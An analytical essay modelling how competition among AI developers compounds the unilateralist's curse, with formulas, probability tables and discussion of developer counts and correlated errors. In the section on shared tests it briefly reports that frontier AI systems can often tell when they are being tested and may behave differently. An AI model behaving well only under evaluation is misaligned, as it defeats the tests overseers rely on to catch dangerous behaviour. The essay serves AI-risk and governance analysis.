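# How competitive pressure compounds the unilateralist's curse among AI developers

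## The unilateralist's curse and the AI race as two separate problems

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when several well-meaning parties can each carry it out alone. Each party judges for itself whether the act would do good, and one favourable judgment is enough for it to happen, so the party that errs most towards optimism decides for everybody. An AI race is a contest in which developers gain by being first and can go faster by accepting more risk. Both ideas help explain why a frontier developer (one able to build AI systems at or near the state of the art) might train or release a system that does more harm than good.

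Writers on AI often mention the unilateralist's curse and the AI race together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that fear of a rival's decisive lead could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. The same passage adds that even actors who try to behave responsibly will disagree about what is safe, which leaves the outcome to the least cautious. The first failure can occur even when a developer recognizes the danger, whereas the second occurs because the least cautious of several responsible developers does not recognize it. Some people argue that competition makes the curse worse, and testing that argument requires distinguishing the two failures.

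### How the curse works

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard account of the curse. In one of its examples, any of twenty technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen consider it and decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the downsides and releases the aerosols, which lowers the temperature for all twenty. The paper also gives a real example from nineteenth-century Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, reportedly expecting little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

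The model behind these stories assumes that every agent wants the common good and acts only if it thinks the act would serve it, so no agent is greedy or reckless. It also assumes that the act has the same value whoever carries it out, that no agent can stop another, and that each agent makes its own estimate, with errors independent of the others'.

Let V* be the true value of the act, that is, its actual effect on the common good, negative if the act is harmful. Nobody knows V*. Each of N agents has only an estimate, V* + d, where d is that agent's estimate error, a random amount as likely to be too high as too low. F is the cumulative distribution function of these errors, so F(x) is the probability that an error comes out at x or below. Faced with a harmful act, an agent holds back when its error is too small to make the estimate positive, which has probability F(−V*). For nothing to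 happen, all N must hold back. Because the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, giving F(−V*)^N. The probability P that at least one agent goes ahead is the remainder:

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose V* = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then F(1) is about 0.841, and a single agent makes the mistake about 16% of the time. With four agents, the probability that all hold back is 0.841 to the fourth power, or 0.501, so P is 49.9%. Bostrom and colleagues say P passes 50% at four agents, but it is still just below 50% there and reaches 58% with five. The table adds a few more group sizes and a more harmful act.

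| Agents able to act (N) | P when V* = −1 | P when V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

Further down the table, the agents are just as careful, but there are more of them, so there are more chances for one to be badly wrong. With four or five agents, the most optimistic estimate is on average about one standard deviation above the truth, so an act that does that much harm goes ahead about half the time. Adding agents makes the average estimate more accurate, but whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic one. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proves that P approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors are capped at a size too small to make the act look good to anyone.

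Good acts are rarely missed in this way. If V* is +1, five agents all wrongly hold back only about once in ten thousand times. The agents' errors are symmetric, but the outcomes still favor action because one agent can go ahead however many others hold back. The asymmetry reverses when a project needs everyone's consent, since a single pessimist can then block something worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse with the sign changed.

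"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Principle of Conformity" bases its model on the winner's curse from auction theory. If bidders' estimates are right on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value and so overpays. The same arithmetic applies to the unilateralist's curse, but its agents, unlike bidders, don't want something for themselves.

An explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *The Unilateralist's Curse*, uses the term more broadly, to include cases in which the actors differ in their moral judgments or in how much risk they will tolerate. Those differences are a reasonable concern, but they need a different remedy. Two developers who disagree about whether a 5% chance of disaster is acceptable will still disagree after both learn that the figure is exactly 5%. From here on, "the curse" refers only to cases where the problem lies in the actors'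 estimates.

### How an AI race works

A race among AI developers requires some advantage to going first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual ones: patents and secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. The race may be a perpetual one to stay ahead, and the pressure lasts as long as the gaps between developers are small and being ahead is valuable. Testing a system takes time and money, so developers who test less can release sooner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the everyday form of this, in which one competitor announces a breakthrough and others rush out their own releases and cut short planned safety evaluations.

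This can happen even if no one is mistaken about the danger. Suppose two developers each have a system nearly ready, and each can either test it properly or hurry it out. A hurried release adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each developer would lose 100 units, so it adds 5 units to each developer's expected loss. A developer that hurries while its rival tests also takes 8 units of business from that rival.

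If both test, neither gains or loses. If one hurries alone, it comes out 3 units ahead (8 − 5) and its rival 13 behind (−8 − 5). If both hurry, neither takes business from the other and each expects to lose 10. Each developer therefore does 3 units better by hurrying, whether its rival tests (3 instead of 0) or hurries (−10 instead of −13). So both hurry, and both end up 10 units worse off than if they had tested, even though they knew every number beforehand and agreed on all of them.

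Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the real contest over AI has this structure is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that it does not, and that racing fails even as a selfish strategy. The example shows only that a race can occur even when the competitors' beliefs are accurate.

The same holds in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), whose model gave the subject much of its vocabulary. Each team picks a level of safety, knows exactly what chance of disaster goes with it, and may still pick a low level in order to win. Bostrom also helped develop the model of the unilateralist's curse, which came out the same year. In that model, the actors make errors in their estimates and have no prize to compete for.

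### Two questions that separate them

Would perfect shared knowledge of the risk stop the act? And would removing the prize stop it?

Knowledge would fully solve the unilateralist's curse. If every agent knew that V* was −1, every agent would decline and P would fall to zero. Removing the prize would change nothing, since there was none. In the race example, however, the two developers already have perfect knowledge and still hurry. If the 8 units of business were removed, a developer would lose 5 units by hurrying and gain nothing, so both would test.

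de Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, draw a related line through the whole field, between situations in which serving the collective interest also serves each party's own and situations in which it does not. Under the curse everyone wants the same outcome and somebody misjudges how to get it. In a race, what is best for each is bad for all.

News about the risk can end a race if it is bad enough. If the developers had learned that a hurried release adds nine percentage points to the risk instead of five, they would lose 9 units by hurrying and gain only 8, so they would stop. Similarly, in a race model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite result for a race already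 under way. Each side compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first, and since the catastrophe would strike both either way, its size does not affect the choice. This result depends on the rival really being about to deploy something just as dangerous. Sharing the prize, however, can end the race in Tan's model too.

Tan also conflates the two problems, presenting an incentive to race as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse. He considers a developer that believes its own safety work is better than its rival's and therefore feels a duty to deploy first. The worse the possible catastrophe, the stronger the duty. But the curse assumes that an act has the same value whoever carries it out, whereas for Tan's developer the value depends on who acts. At least one developer is probably mistaken, since two rivals cannot each be safer than the other, but the mistake is about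 relative competence, and it speeds developers up only because they expect someone to deploy.

In note 8 of the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues observe that self-interested agents can act against the common good in two ways. Their interests may diverge from the common good, so that an act benefits them and harms everyone else, or they may overestimate how much an act will benefit them. The AI race as defined above is a case of diverging interests. Overestimating one's own benefit is closer to the winner's curse, as when a developer gives up safety to capture a market that turns out to be worth very little. A better estimate of the market's value might have stopped that developer, but even perfect knowledge of the risk would not have.

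Some decisions will involve both problems. A developer may underrate the danger a little and want the prize a little, and go ahead only because of the two together. Either remedy would then have stopped it. Another developer may be so wrong about the danger, and so eager for the prize, that neither remedy would have been enough by itself. These mixed cases are the ones that matter for the claim that racing compounds the curse.

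### The compounding argument

The argument has three premises.

1. Competition adds independent decision makers, so that more developers can carry out the same risky act on their own judgment.
2. Competition lowers action thresholds. A developer's action threshold is the lowest estimated value to the common good at which it will go ahead. In the basic model of the curse the threshold is zero; a developer that gains by being first may go ahead on a negative estimate.
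3. Competition rewards optimistic estimates, so that the people making the decisions tend to be those who think the risk is low.

The conclusion is that a harmful act that any single developer could take alone becomes more likely than it would be among well-meaning developers with no rivals. Extra decision makers raise N, while lower thresholds and more optimistic estimates raise the chance that each one goes ahead. The problems would compound in the sense that the exponent N then applies to this larger chance, which a joint model can show exactly. Each premise, if true, would raise P without the others, so refuting one weakens the argument but does not defeat it.

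The claim about numbers fails if competition reduces the number of developers, for instance because the cost of keeping up drives some out of the field or into mergers. It also fails if the newcomers are not independent. Ten developers who all rely on the same tests and make the same error count as one developer in the formula, so P stays at 16%. The numbers might also grow for reasons unrelated to rivalry. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists racing and proliferation as separate dangers, and it attributes the increase in actors able to do frontier development to proliferation, the spread of powerful AI technology to more hands. If the technology would have spread anyway, competition did not cause that increase.

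The claim that competition lowers thresholds fails if going first is worth little. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers often do better because they can borrow from the leader's research and know more about the market and the rules. They argue that a weak first-mover advantage makes a race to the bottom on safety less likely. Competition could even raise thresholds if customers and courts punished unsafe products hard enough. An earlier release is weak evidence that a developer has lowered its threshold, since the developer may have kept the same threshold and come to believe its system is safe.

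The remaining premise, that competition favours optimists, requires developers' errors to tilt systematically towards "safe", not just to scatter more widely. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that a race makes developers more likely to miss that a system is misaligned, meaning, roughly, that its workings conflict with human interests. If hurried testing only made estimates noisier in both directions, it would worsen the curse without any tilt. A tilt is a separate problem. According to the 2013 working paper, optimism bias raises the risk of a harmful act but is "unrelated to the curse", because it could mislead even an agent acting alone. The premise would be false if competition eliminated the optimists, for example because developers who underrate danger suffer expensive failures and fall behind those who judge it better.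 It would also be false if the people who build frontier AI were just as optimistic without rivals, since competition would then not be what favours them.

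## What happens when the two problems are put into one model

Adding two terms to Bostrom and colleagues' published formula for the curse brings the race into the same model. This extension is illustrative and is not theirs. The numbers below show how the terms interact and are not estimates of how likely any real developer is to do harm.

### Adding bias and gain to the formula

In the basic model, a developer acts when its estimate of the act's value, V* + d, is above zero. Competition could raise that estimate or make the developer willing to act on a lower one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists among the causes of the current race people's tendency to ignore uncomfortable facts so they can keep seeing themselves as good, which could raise the estimate, and the profit incentive, which could make a lower estimate acceptable.

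Let b stand for optimism bias, a systematic tilt of every developer's estimate towards "safe". Let g stand for competitive gain, which is what a developer gains for itself by acting instead of waiting, on the same scale as V*. A developer now acts when

V* + d + b + g > 0

It holds back when its error d is no larger than −V* − b − g, which has probability F(−V* − b − g). The chance that at least one of N developers goes ahead is then

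P = 1 − F(−V* − b − g)^N

When b and g are both zero, this is the original formula. Because b and g appear only as a sum, we can write s = b + g and call s the combined shift.

The errors again follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so a shift of 0.5 is half the size of a typical error. A developer with g = 0.5 and no bias has an action threshold of −0.5, so it will go ahead on an estimate of −0.4, accepting a small loss to everyone for a gain to itself. A developer with b = 0.5 and no competitive gain would refuse that trade. But if its random error is zero, it estimates the value of an act worth −0.4 as +0.1 and goes ahead too.

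g measures how much better acting is than waiting, so it can be large even when acting has negative value. This happens in Tan's race model, where developers deploy even though the risk-adjusted value of deploying is negative.

Developers in the joint model still behave fairly well, because they count the harm to everyone. In the earlier two-developer example, both hurried because each counted only its own loss. A developer in the joint model would weigh the full 10 units of harm against its gain of 8 and would test properly. It would hurry only if the prize were bigger than the harm to everyone, or if it made a mistake.

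For simplicity, all developers in the model share the same b and g, their errors are independent (although shared tests would correlate them), and no developer adjusts its threshold by reasoning about what the others will do.

### What the numbers look like

The table compares one developer with five, with and without a shift. Its last column shows what P would be if the increase from the extra developers alone and the increase from the shift alone were added to the starting chance.

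| V* | s | One, no shift | Five, no shift | One, with shift | Five, with shift | If effects just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 16% | 58% | 31% | 84% | 73% |
| −3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 16% | 58% | 16% |
| −1 | 2 | 16% | 58% | 84% | 99.99% | 126% |

In the top row, the act is moderately harmful and the shift is small. Going from one developer to five adds 42 percentage points, and the shift adds 15 for a single developer. Together they add 68, about 11 points more than the sum of the separate effects, because the shift nearly doubles the chance of going ahead for each of the five developers. For this act and five developers, that surplus is close to its maximum, which occurs at a shift of about 0.56. The surplus is gone by a shift of about 1.16.

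The middle row matters more for catastrophic risk. Without a shift, the curse rarely leads to acts that are plainly bad. When V* is −3, a developer goes ahead only if it overestimates the act's value by at least three standard deviations, and even with five developers, the chance that at least one does so is below 1%. A competitive shift of 2 raises this chance to 58%, the same as for five unshifted developers facing a much less harmful act with V* = −1.

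Rendall and colleagues quote a warning of this kind from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology rather than fall behind. Those officials would see the danger, so in the model they would have a large g.

The figures for V* = −3 depend on how common extreme errors are. Under a Laplace distribution, which has the same standard deviation here but more very large errors, five developers go ahead 3.5% of the time with no shift and 48% of the time with a shift of 2. This increase is smaller than the one in the earlier figures, but still large.

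In the bottom row, a shift of 2 already makes a lone developer go ahead with the V* = −1 act 84% of the time, so four more developers can add at most 16 points. The total is therefore less than the sum of the two separate effects, which would give an impossible 126%. This limits the compounding argument, because where competitive pressure is very strong relative to the harm, cutting the field from five developers to one would help little unless the pressure also fell. For the V* = −3 act, cutting the field to one would lower P from 58% to 16%, and removing the shift instead would lower it to 0.7%.

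### In what sense the effects multiply

Whether the joint effect beats the sum depends on where P starts, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A change of scale removes that ceiling. Since 1 − P equals F(−V* − s)^N, taking natural logarithms gives

−ln(1 − P) = N × [−ln F(−V* − s)]

The quantity on the left is zero when the act cannot happen and grows without limit as the act becomes certain. Statisticians who study survival times call it the cumulative hazard. The right side is the number of developers times a per-developer term. The shift affects only that term, so on this scale the effects of the shift and the number of developers always multiply.

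For V* = −1 and no shift, each developer's term is 0.173. A shift of 0.5 multiplies it by 2.1, to 0.369, and having five developers multiplies the total by 5. Together they multiply the total by about 10.7, from 0.173 to 1.84, which converts back to P = 84%. For V* = −3, a shift of 2 multiplies the term by 128, and having five developers raises the combined factor to 640. The effects also multiply in the bottom row of the table, but P is too close to 100% there to show it.

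When P is small, the change of scale is hardly needed, because −ln(1 − P) is almost equal to P and the two effects also roughly multiply on the ordinary probability scale. With V* = −3 and a shift of only 0.5, having five developers makes the act 5 times as likely, and the shift makes it 4.6 times as likely. Together they make it about 23 times as likely, raising P from 0.13% to 3.1%. A developer that looked only at its own chance of acting, which is 0.6% with the shift, would miss most of that increase.

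The multiplication holds for any distribution of errors as long as they are independent. If developers have different shifts, their individual terms add up instead. With normal errors, a group with uneven shifts is always more dangerous than one with the same average shift spread evenly, because a developer's term rises faster and faster as its shift grows. Four careful developers therefore do not make up for one that is under heavy pressure. If V* is −1, four developers have no shift and the fifth has a shift of 2, P is 92%, compared with 80% if all five have a shift of 0.4.

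### Why launches alone cannot reveal the cause

Five developers with a bias of b = 0.5 and no competitive gain go ahead with the V* = −1 act 84% of the time. The rate is the same for five with a competitive gain of g = 0.5 and no bias, or for five with any b and g that add up to 0.5. Someone who had a complete record of launches and refusals, and knew the true value of every act, could therefore work out only b + g, not b or g separately.

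The cause still matters, because bias and gain respond to different remedies. In the joint model, perfect shared knowledge sets d and b to zero, and removing the prize sets g to zero. Apply these to the V* = −1 act with a shift of 2, where five developers are almost certain to go ahead:

- If the whole shift is bias, perfect knowledge stops everyone, while removing the prize changes nothing.
- If the whole shift is gain, perfect knowledge makes matters slightly worse. Every developer now knows that the harm is 1 and its own gain is 2, and acts. Removing the prize lowers P to 58%, because random errors remain.

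When the gain is smaller than the harm, as with V* = −1 and g = 0.5, a developer that knew the facts would hold back with or without the prize. But when five developers have to guess, at least one launches 84% of the time, compared with 58% without the prize. The extra launches require both the mistakes and the incentive, so this case best fits the word "compounding".

Observers disagree about why AI developers appear to be racing. Matthew Barnett, commenting in May 2025 on the essay *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, argued that the appearance of a race is "epistemic, not game-theoretic". Drawing on a model by Chad Jones, he reasoned that a catastrophe would kill a developer's own staff and wipe out its investors, while higher incomes and medical breakthroughs would reach people far beyond the winning company. He concluded that private and social interests largely coincide, and that developers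 choose different speeds because they estimate risk and growth differently. His view implies that g in the formula is close to zero. Tan attributes the same hurry to developers' incentives.

Barnett's reasoning establishes less about g than it seems to. A developer that would suffer from the catastrophe too has a reason to care about V*. But its competitive gain depends on what it wins by acting instead of waiting. That could be the difference between large profits and bankruptcy, and the difference remains even if the catastrophe would be shared. Barnett also includes disagreement about how much economic growth matters, which is a difference in values and would also look like a shift in a record of launches.

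One of Tan's proposals, making developers privately liable for twice the catastrophic loss, shows how much can depend on the split. He finds that it removes the incentive to deploy recklessly. Nobody could collect after an existential catastrophe, but in his model the threat of liability deters developers beforehand. Such liability works by reducing g, by an amount that depends on how likely the developer thinks a disaster is. A developer biased enough to think disaster almost impossible will expect to pay almost nothing, so the policy would be weakest against the developers with the largest b.

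### Whether optimism bias belongs in the model

Bostrom and colleagues remark in note 9 of the 2013 working paper that optimism bias is "unrelated to the curse". This is an objection to treating the two together.

They are right about where the error comes from. A lone developer with b = 0.5 goes ahead with the V* = −1 act 31% of the time instead of 16%. No group is involved, so the curse does not explain the extra 15 percentage points.

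The damage the bias does depends on the size of the group. Among five developers, the same bias adds 26 points. The damage from having a group also depends on the bias, since going from one developer to five adds 42 points without the bias and 53 with it. The compounding argument requires only that each problem makes the other worse, so the two can have separate causes.

In the same note, Bostrom and colleagues say that if estimates lean towards pessimism instead, the curse may in some cases usefully offset the excess caution, though they think such cases may be rare. In the joint model, each of five developers would need a pessimism bias of about 0.83 for the group to be no more likely than one unbiased developer to go ahead with the V* = −1 act. In the same way, an optimism bias can add to the curse.

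Note 9 is most useful as a warning about remedies. Bostrom and colleagues propose, as one remedy for the curse, a majority vote among the parties able to act. With five unbiased developers and V* = −1, a majority would wrongly favour the act 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one developer goes ahead by itself. The vote works by discarding extreme estimates, so it cannot remove an error that everyone shares. Bostrom and colleagues claim that voting reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. If all five developers share a bias of b = 0.5, a majority gets it wrong 17% of the time, and with b = 2 this rises to 97%.

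### Whether unilateral action is mostly good

A different objection is that people who can act alone will act more often, but that this is mostly good. The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by defying the views or rules around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who pressed doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. According to the post, conformity, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things already hold people back, so a general principle of deferring to others would slow progress further. If that is right, competition might also be good, since it pushes people to act.

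Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks set off much of what people now regard as progress, and that it is far from clear that more conformity would have improved history. In the 2013 version they admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They offer three possible explanations for this record. Successes may be easier to remember than failures. Centuries of betting on science could amount to one large bet that paid off by luck. Or other forces may have held people back so strongly that the curse moved the world closer to the right amount of independent action.

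The joint model gives the objection some support. When V* is +1, a lone developer with no shift goes ahead 84% of the time, missing about one good opportunity in six, while five developers almost never miss it. But competition can add very little to this, because five unshifted developers go ahead 97% of the time even when the act is barely worth doing, with V* just above zero. A shift of 0.5 can therefore prevent developers from missing at most 3% of good acts, but it causes them to go ahead with an extra 26% of acts with V* = −1.

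The result changes if developers are too cautious. If each one refuses to act unless its estimate is above 2, a single developer takes a good act with V* = +1 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of five acts is 58%, or 84% with a shift of 0.5. These figures match the top row of the table, but here every launch is beneficial. For a harmful act with V* = −1, the chance that at least one of five acts is only 3%, even with the shift. If developers were this cautious, the post would be right about unilateral action, and competition would also improve outcomes.

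The disagreement is partly about how cautious people are to begin with, and the historical examples come mostly from people who had strong private reasons not to act. One commenter on the post discusses the Pentagon Papers, the secret study of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked. Most of the officials who could have leaked it had taken part in the conduct it exposed, so their g in the formula was negative. The commenter concludes that the curse no longer implies too much action once people have motives other than the common good. That follows when those motives discourage action, as they did for the officials. An AI developer that launches first can expect customers and investment, so its g is positive and the tendency to act too often becomes stronger. Bostrom and colleagues see a similar change in science, where honours now go to whoever is first and the old bias against independent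 action may have mostly disappeared.

The other part of the disagreement is about how many of the acts are good. Suppose every act is worth either +1 or −1. Five developers with a shift of 0.5 then produce a better result than a single unshifted developer only if more than about 81% of the acts are good. Ordinary products might well meet that threshold. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out that a market economy depends on entrepreneurs trying ideas that most people consider worthless. He also argues that a researcher who is competing with many others and finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because the later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers.

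Armstrong, also the lead author of *Racing to the Precipice*, thinks the curse needs attention where society has no such safeguards. He lists small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he placed future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three categories. He adds that because there is little data on rare disasters, judgments about them rest heavily on theory and vary widely between actors.

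If the standard deviation of the errors doubles from 1 to 2, the chance that at least one of five developers with no shift goes ahead with the V* = −3 act rises from 0.7% to 29%. A shift of 2 then raises it to 84%. According to the LessWrong post, weapons technology calls for particular caution, but the harms there are widely understood and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The 0.7% figure is consistent with this for people who judge the harm fairly accurately and have nothing to gain.

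## Whether competition adds independent decision makers

In the basic model, going from one developer to five raises the chance of a moderately harmful act (V* = −1) from 16% to 58%. Competition has that effect only if it brings in developers who would not otherwise exist and whose mistakes are independent of one another. Competition has helped to create new laboratories, though it is less clear that many of them can match the leaders. The new laboratories also have much in common with the firms their founders left.

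### How many developers there are

The number of independent decision makers depends on what a developer must be able to do to count as one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five of the top frontier developers, not all of them. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most mental work as well as competent people do. A project can have this goal and still be far from having the means to reach it.

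Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is a more useful measure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats a model as near the frontier if its training used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. The historical median is three such models a year. If the number keeps growing by 11% a year, it will reach 11 in 2030, but the trend is weak. In the conservative scenario, the number stays at three because only one or two developers keep up the spending. In the aggressive scenario, it reaches 56. One developer can train several models in a year, so there may be fewer developers than models.

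The count grows much faster at a fixed level of compute. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The median projection is about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The frontier can therefore stay small while dozens of developers gain capabilities that only the leaders had a few years earlier.

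Better methods widen this group further by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Rendall and colleagues think these improvements will probably, in the long run, let people build even superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model or train it further without paying for the original training run. The company DeepSeek made its R1 model by training its earlier V3 model further, and Epoch AI counts the two as one model. Epoch AI's projections therefore leave out most of what people do with published weights.

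A developer can publish a model's weights alone, and doing so increases the number of parties who can take the next unilateral step. Bostrom and colleagues describe an older case. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it.

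### Where new developers come from

Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, recalls a time when frontier AI seemed closed to start-ups because it required too much capital and the big cloud companies had already partnered with their chosen laboratories. Over the next three years, by the firm's count, more than 40 "neolabs" raised $40 billion. These are start-ups, typically founded by researchers from a leading laboratory, that pursue technical breakthroughs before products. Another investor, Leonis Capital, counts 119 neolabs with $94.3 billion of investment since 2024, according to *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 新浪科技. That count includes companies working on robotics and AI for science, and most of the companies have no revenue yet.

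Some of these companies raise very large sums within months of starting. Mirendil launched in June 2026 and had raised another $1 billion by November (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Discovery Loop, founded in August by former Google researchers, closed a $1.2 billion seed round within about three months. In *Our Seed Round*, its chief executive, Dean (2026), writes that its 43 people already run experiments on a scale comparable to that of much larger organisations. But investors and founders have an interest in describing the frontier as open, and Radical Ventures co-led Discovery Loop's round.

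People also start companies simply because a technology has become valuable, so a rush of new laboratories does not show that rivalry led to their founding. Founders who wanted an alternative to a particular developer are better evidence. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit. The two co-founded OpenAI that December. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) notes that former OpenAI executives went on to found Anthropic. Disagreements over safety were a widely reported reason for the split. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, started xAI in 2023. In a Fox News interview that April he complained that OpenAI was training its AI to be politically correct, and promised a truth-seeking alternative.

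In each case, people who distrusted one developer founded another. Founders have reasons to present their departure as a matter of principle, but whatever their full motives were, all three companies became frontier developers.

Governments behave similarly. S&P Global (2026) reports that India's $1.25 billion AI mission is funding homegrown models and datasets to reduce reliance on Western systems, and that Canada, China, France, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are making their own investments.

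A newcomer that is more careful than the firm its founders left adds very little danger by itself. If five ordinary developers face the V* = −1 act, adding a sixth like them raises P from 58% to about 64%. Adding a sixth that acts only if its estimate is above 2 raises P by less than 0.1 percentage points. If Anthropic began as the more careful company, its founding supports the compounding argument only if competition later made it less careful.

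### What keeps the number down

The largest training runs are becoming too expensive for most entrants. In Epoch AI's median projection, the hardware for the largest cluster will cost about $200 billion by 2030. Discovery Loop's seed round would cover 0.6% of that. Some new laboratories hope to avoid competing on size. Flapping Airplanes, for example, raised $1 billion to train AI with less data and compute (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). If that works and the method spreads, the frontier will become cheaper for other developers to reach.

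The leading laboratories control only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had between 20% and 30% of it, and Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory together had roughly 15%. Much of the rest was used for cloud services, recommendation systems and other work unrelated to frontier models. A new developer with enough money could rent some of that compute.

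Keeping a team together may be harder. Thinking Machines Lab, founded in February 2025, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation and has since been losing key staff to larger AI companies, according to Verdict. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered its projections of how much one neolab would raise, partly because an early acquisition looked increasingly likely. Researchers are in such demand that a team can leave a large company and raise a billion dollars, but that demand also gives large companies a reason to buy the team back.

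Competition has clearly increased the number of laboratories trying to build advanced AI, but it is less certain whether it has increased the number at the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reached the frontier. The newest laboratories have raised money, but most have not yet shown that they can reach it.

### Why developers may make the same mistakes

The formula assumes independent errors, but AI developers share much of their training and experience. Mirendil's chief executive co-led a team at Google DeepMind, and David Silver, who founded Ineffable Intelligence with a $1.1 billion seed round, also came from DeepMind. Researchers who change firms take their methods with them, along with any assumptions that nobody at the old firm questioned.

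Their investors also overlap. Google or its parent company, Alphabet, has invested in Anthropic, Mirendil and Discovery Loop while running its own frontier laboratory. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, has also invested in Discovery Loop. But shared investors mostly give developers similar incentives, which would show up in g, and don't necessarily lead them to misjudge a risk in the same way.

Shared tests are a more direct cause of shared error. If a standard evaluation misses a dangerous behaviour, every developer that relies on it will probably miss the behaviour too. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A system that behaved well only under test could raise every developer's estimate at once. For that one decision, the effect would be the same as an optimism bias b common to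 all developers. Over many decisions, shared random errors differ from this bias because some of them are too pessimistic.

Competition can also make developers' errors less alike. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped using Scale AI, a company that labels training data, after Meta's deal for it, S&P Global reports, so rivalry removed a supplier they had shared. Racing is also likely to promote secrecy, according to Rendall and colleagues, and developers that keep safety findings to themselves cannot correct one another. Their errors would then be more independent and probably larger, and both changes make the curse worse.

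### What correlated errors do to the numbers

Suppose each developer's error has two parts, one shared by everybody and one private. If r is the correlation between any two developers' errors, then

d = √r × c + √(1 − r) × e

where c is the shared part, e is the private part, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard deviation of d is still 1, so a lone developer still goes ahead with the V* = −1 act 16% of the time.

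With r = 0.5, a developer holds back when e is at most √2 − c. For a given c, all five hold back with probability F(√2 − c)^5. This is 66% when the shared part is zero and 13% when the shared part is one standard deviation too optimistic. Averaging over all values of c gives 58.6%, so P is 41.4%. The table compares this result with those for independent errors and for identical errors. Its last two columns give the chance that a majority, or all five, would mistakenly judge the act to be good.

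| Correlation between errors | At least one of five | At least three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 58% | 3% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% | 1.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Five developers whose judgments have a correlation of 0.5 are about as dangerous as three independent ones. Twenty are about as dangerous as six, and the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is 65%, compared with 97% if all twenty were independent. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the true correlation could be higher or lower.

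Correlation offers less protection against very harmful acts. When V* = −3 and there is no bias or competitive gain, at least one of five independent developers goes ahead 0.67% of the time, and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors lowers this only to 0.61%. Errors that large are so rare that two developers seldom make them together, even with moderate correlation. Only a correlation close to 1 would bring P near the 0.13% for a single developer.

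Bostrom and colleagues observe that if all agents make the same estimate, the curse is lifted. This is true in the sense that adding agents no longer makes the act more likely. But in the remaining 16% of cases, all five developers are wrong together and none is left to object. The average number of developers that misjudge the act is 0.79 in every row of the table, so as correlation rises, the same average number of mistakes is concentrated in fewer, larger failures.

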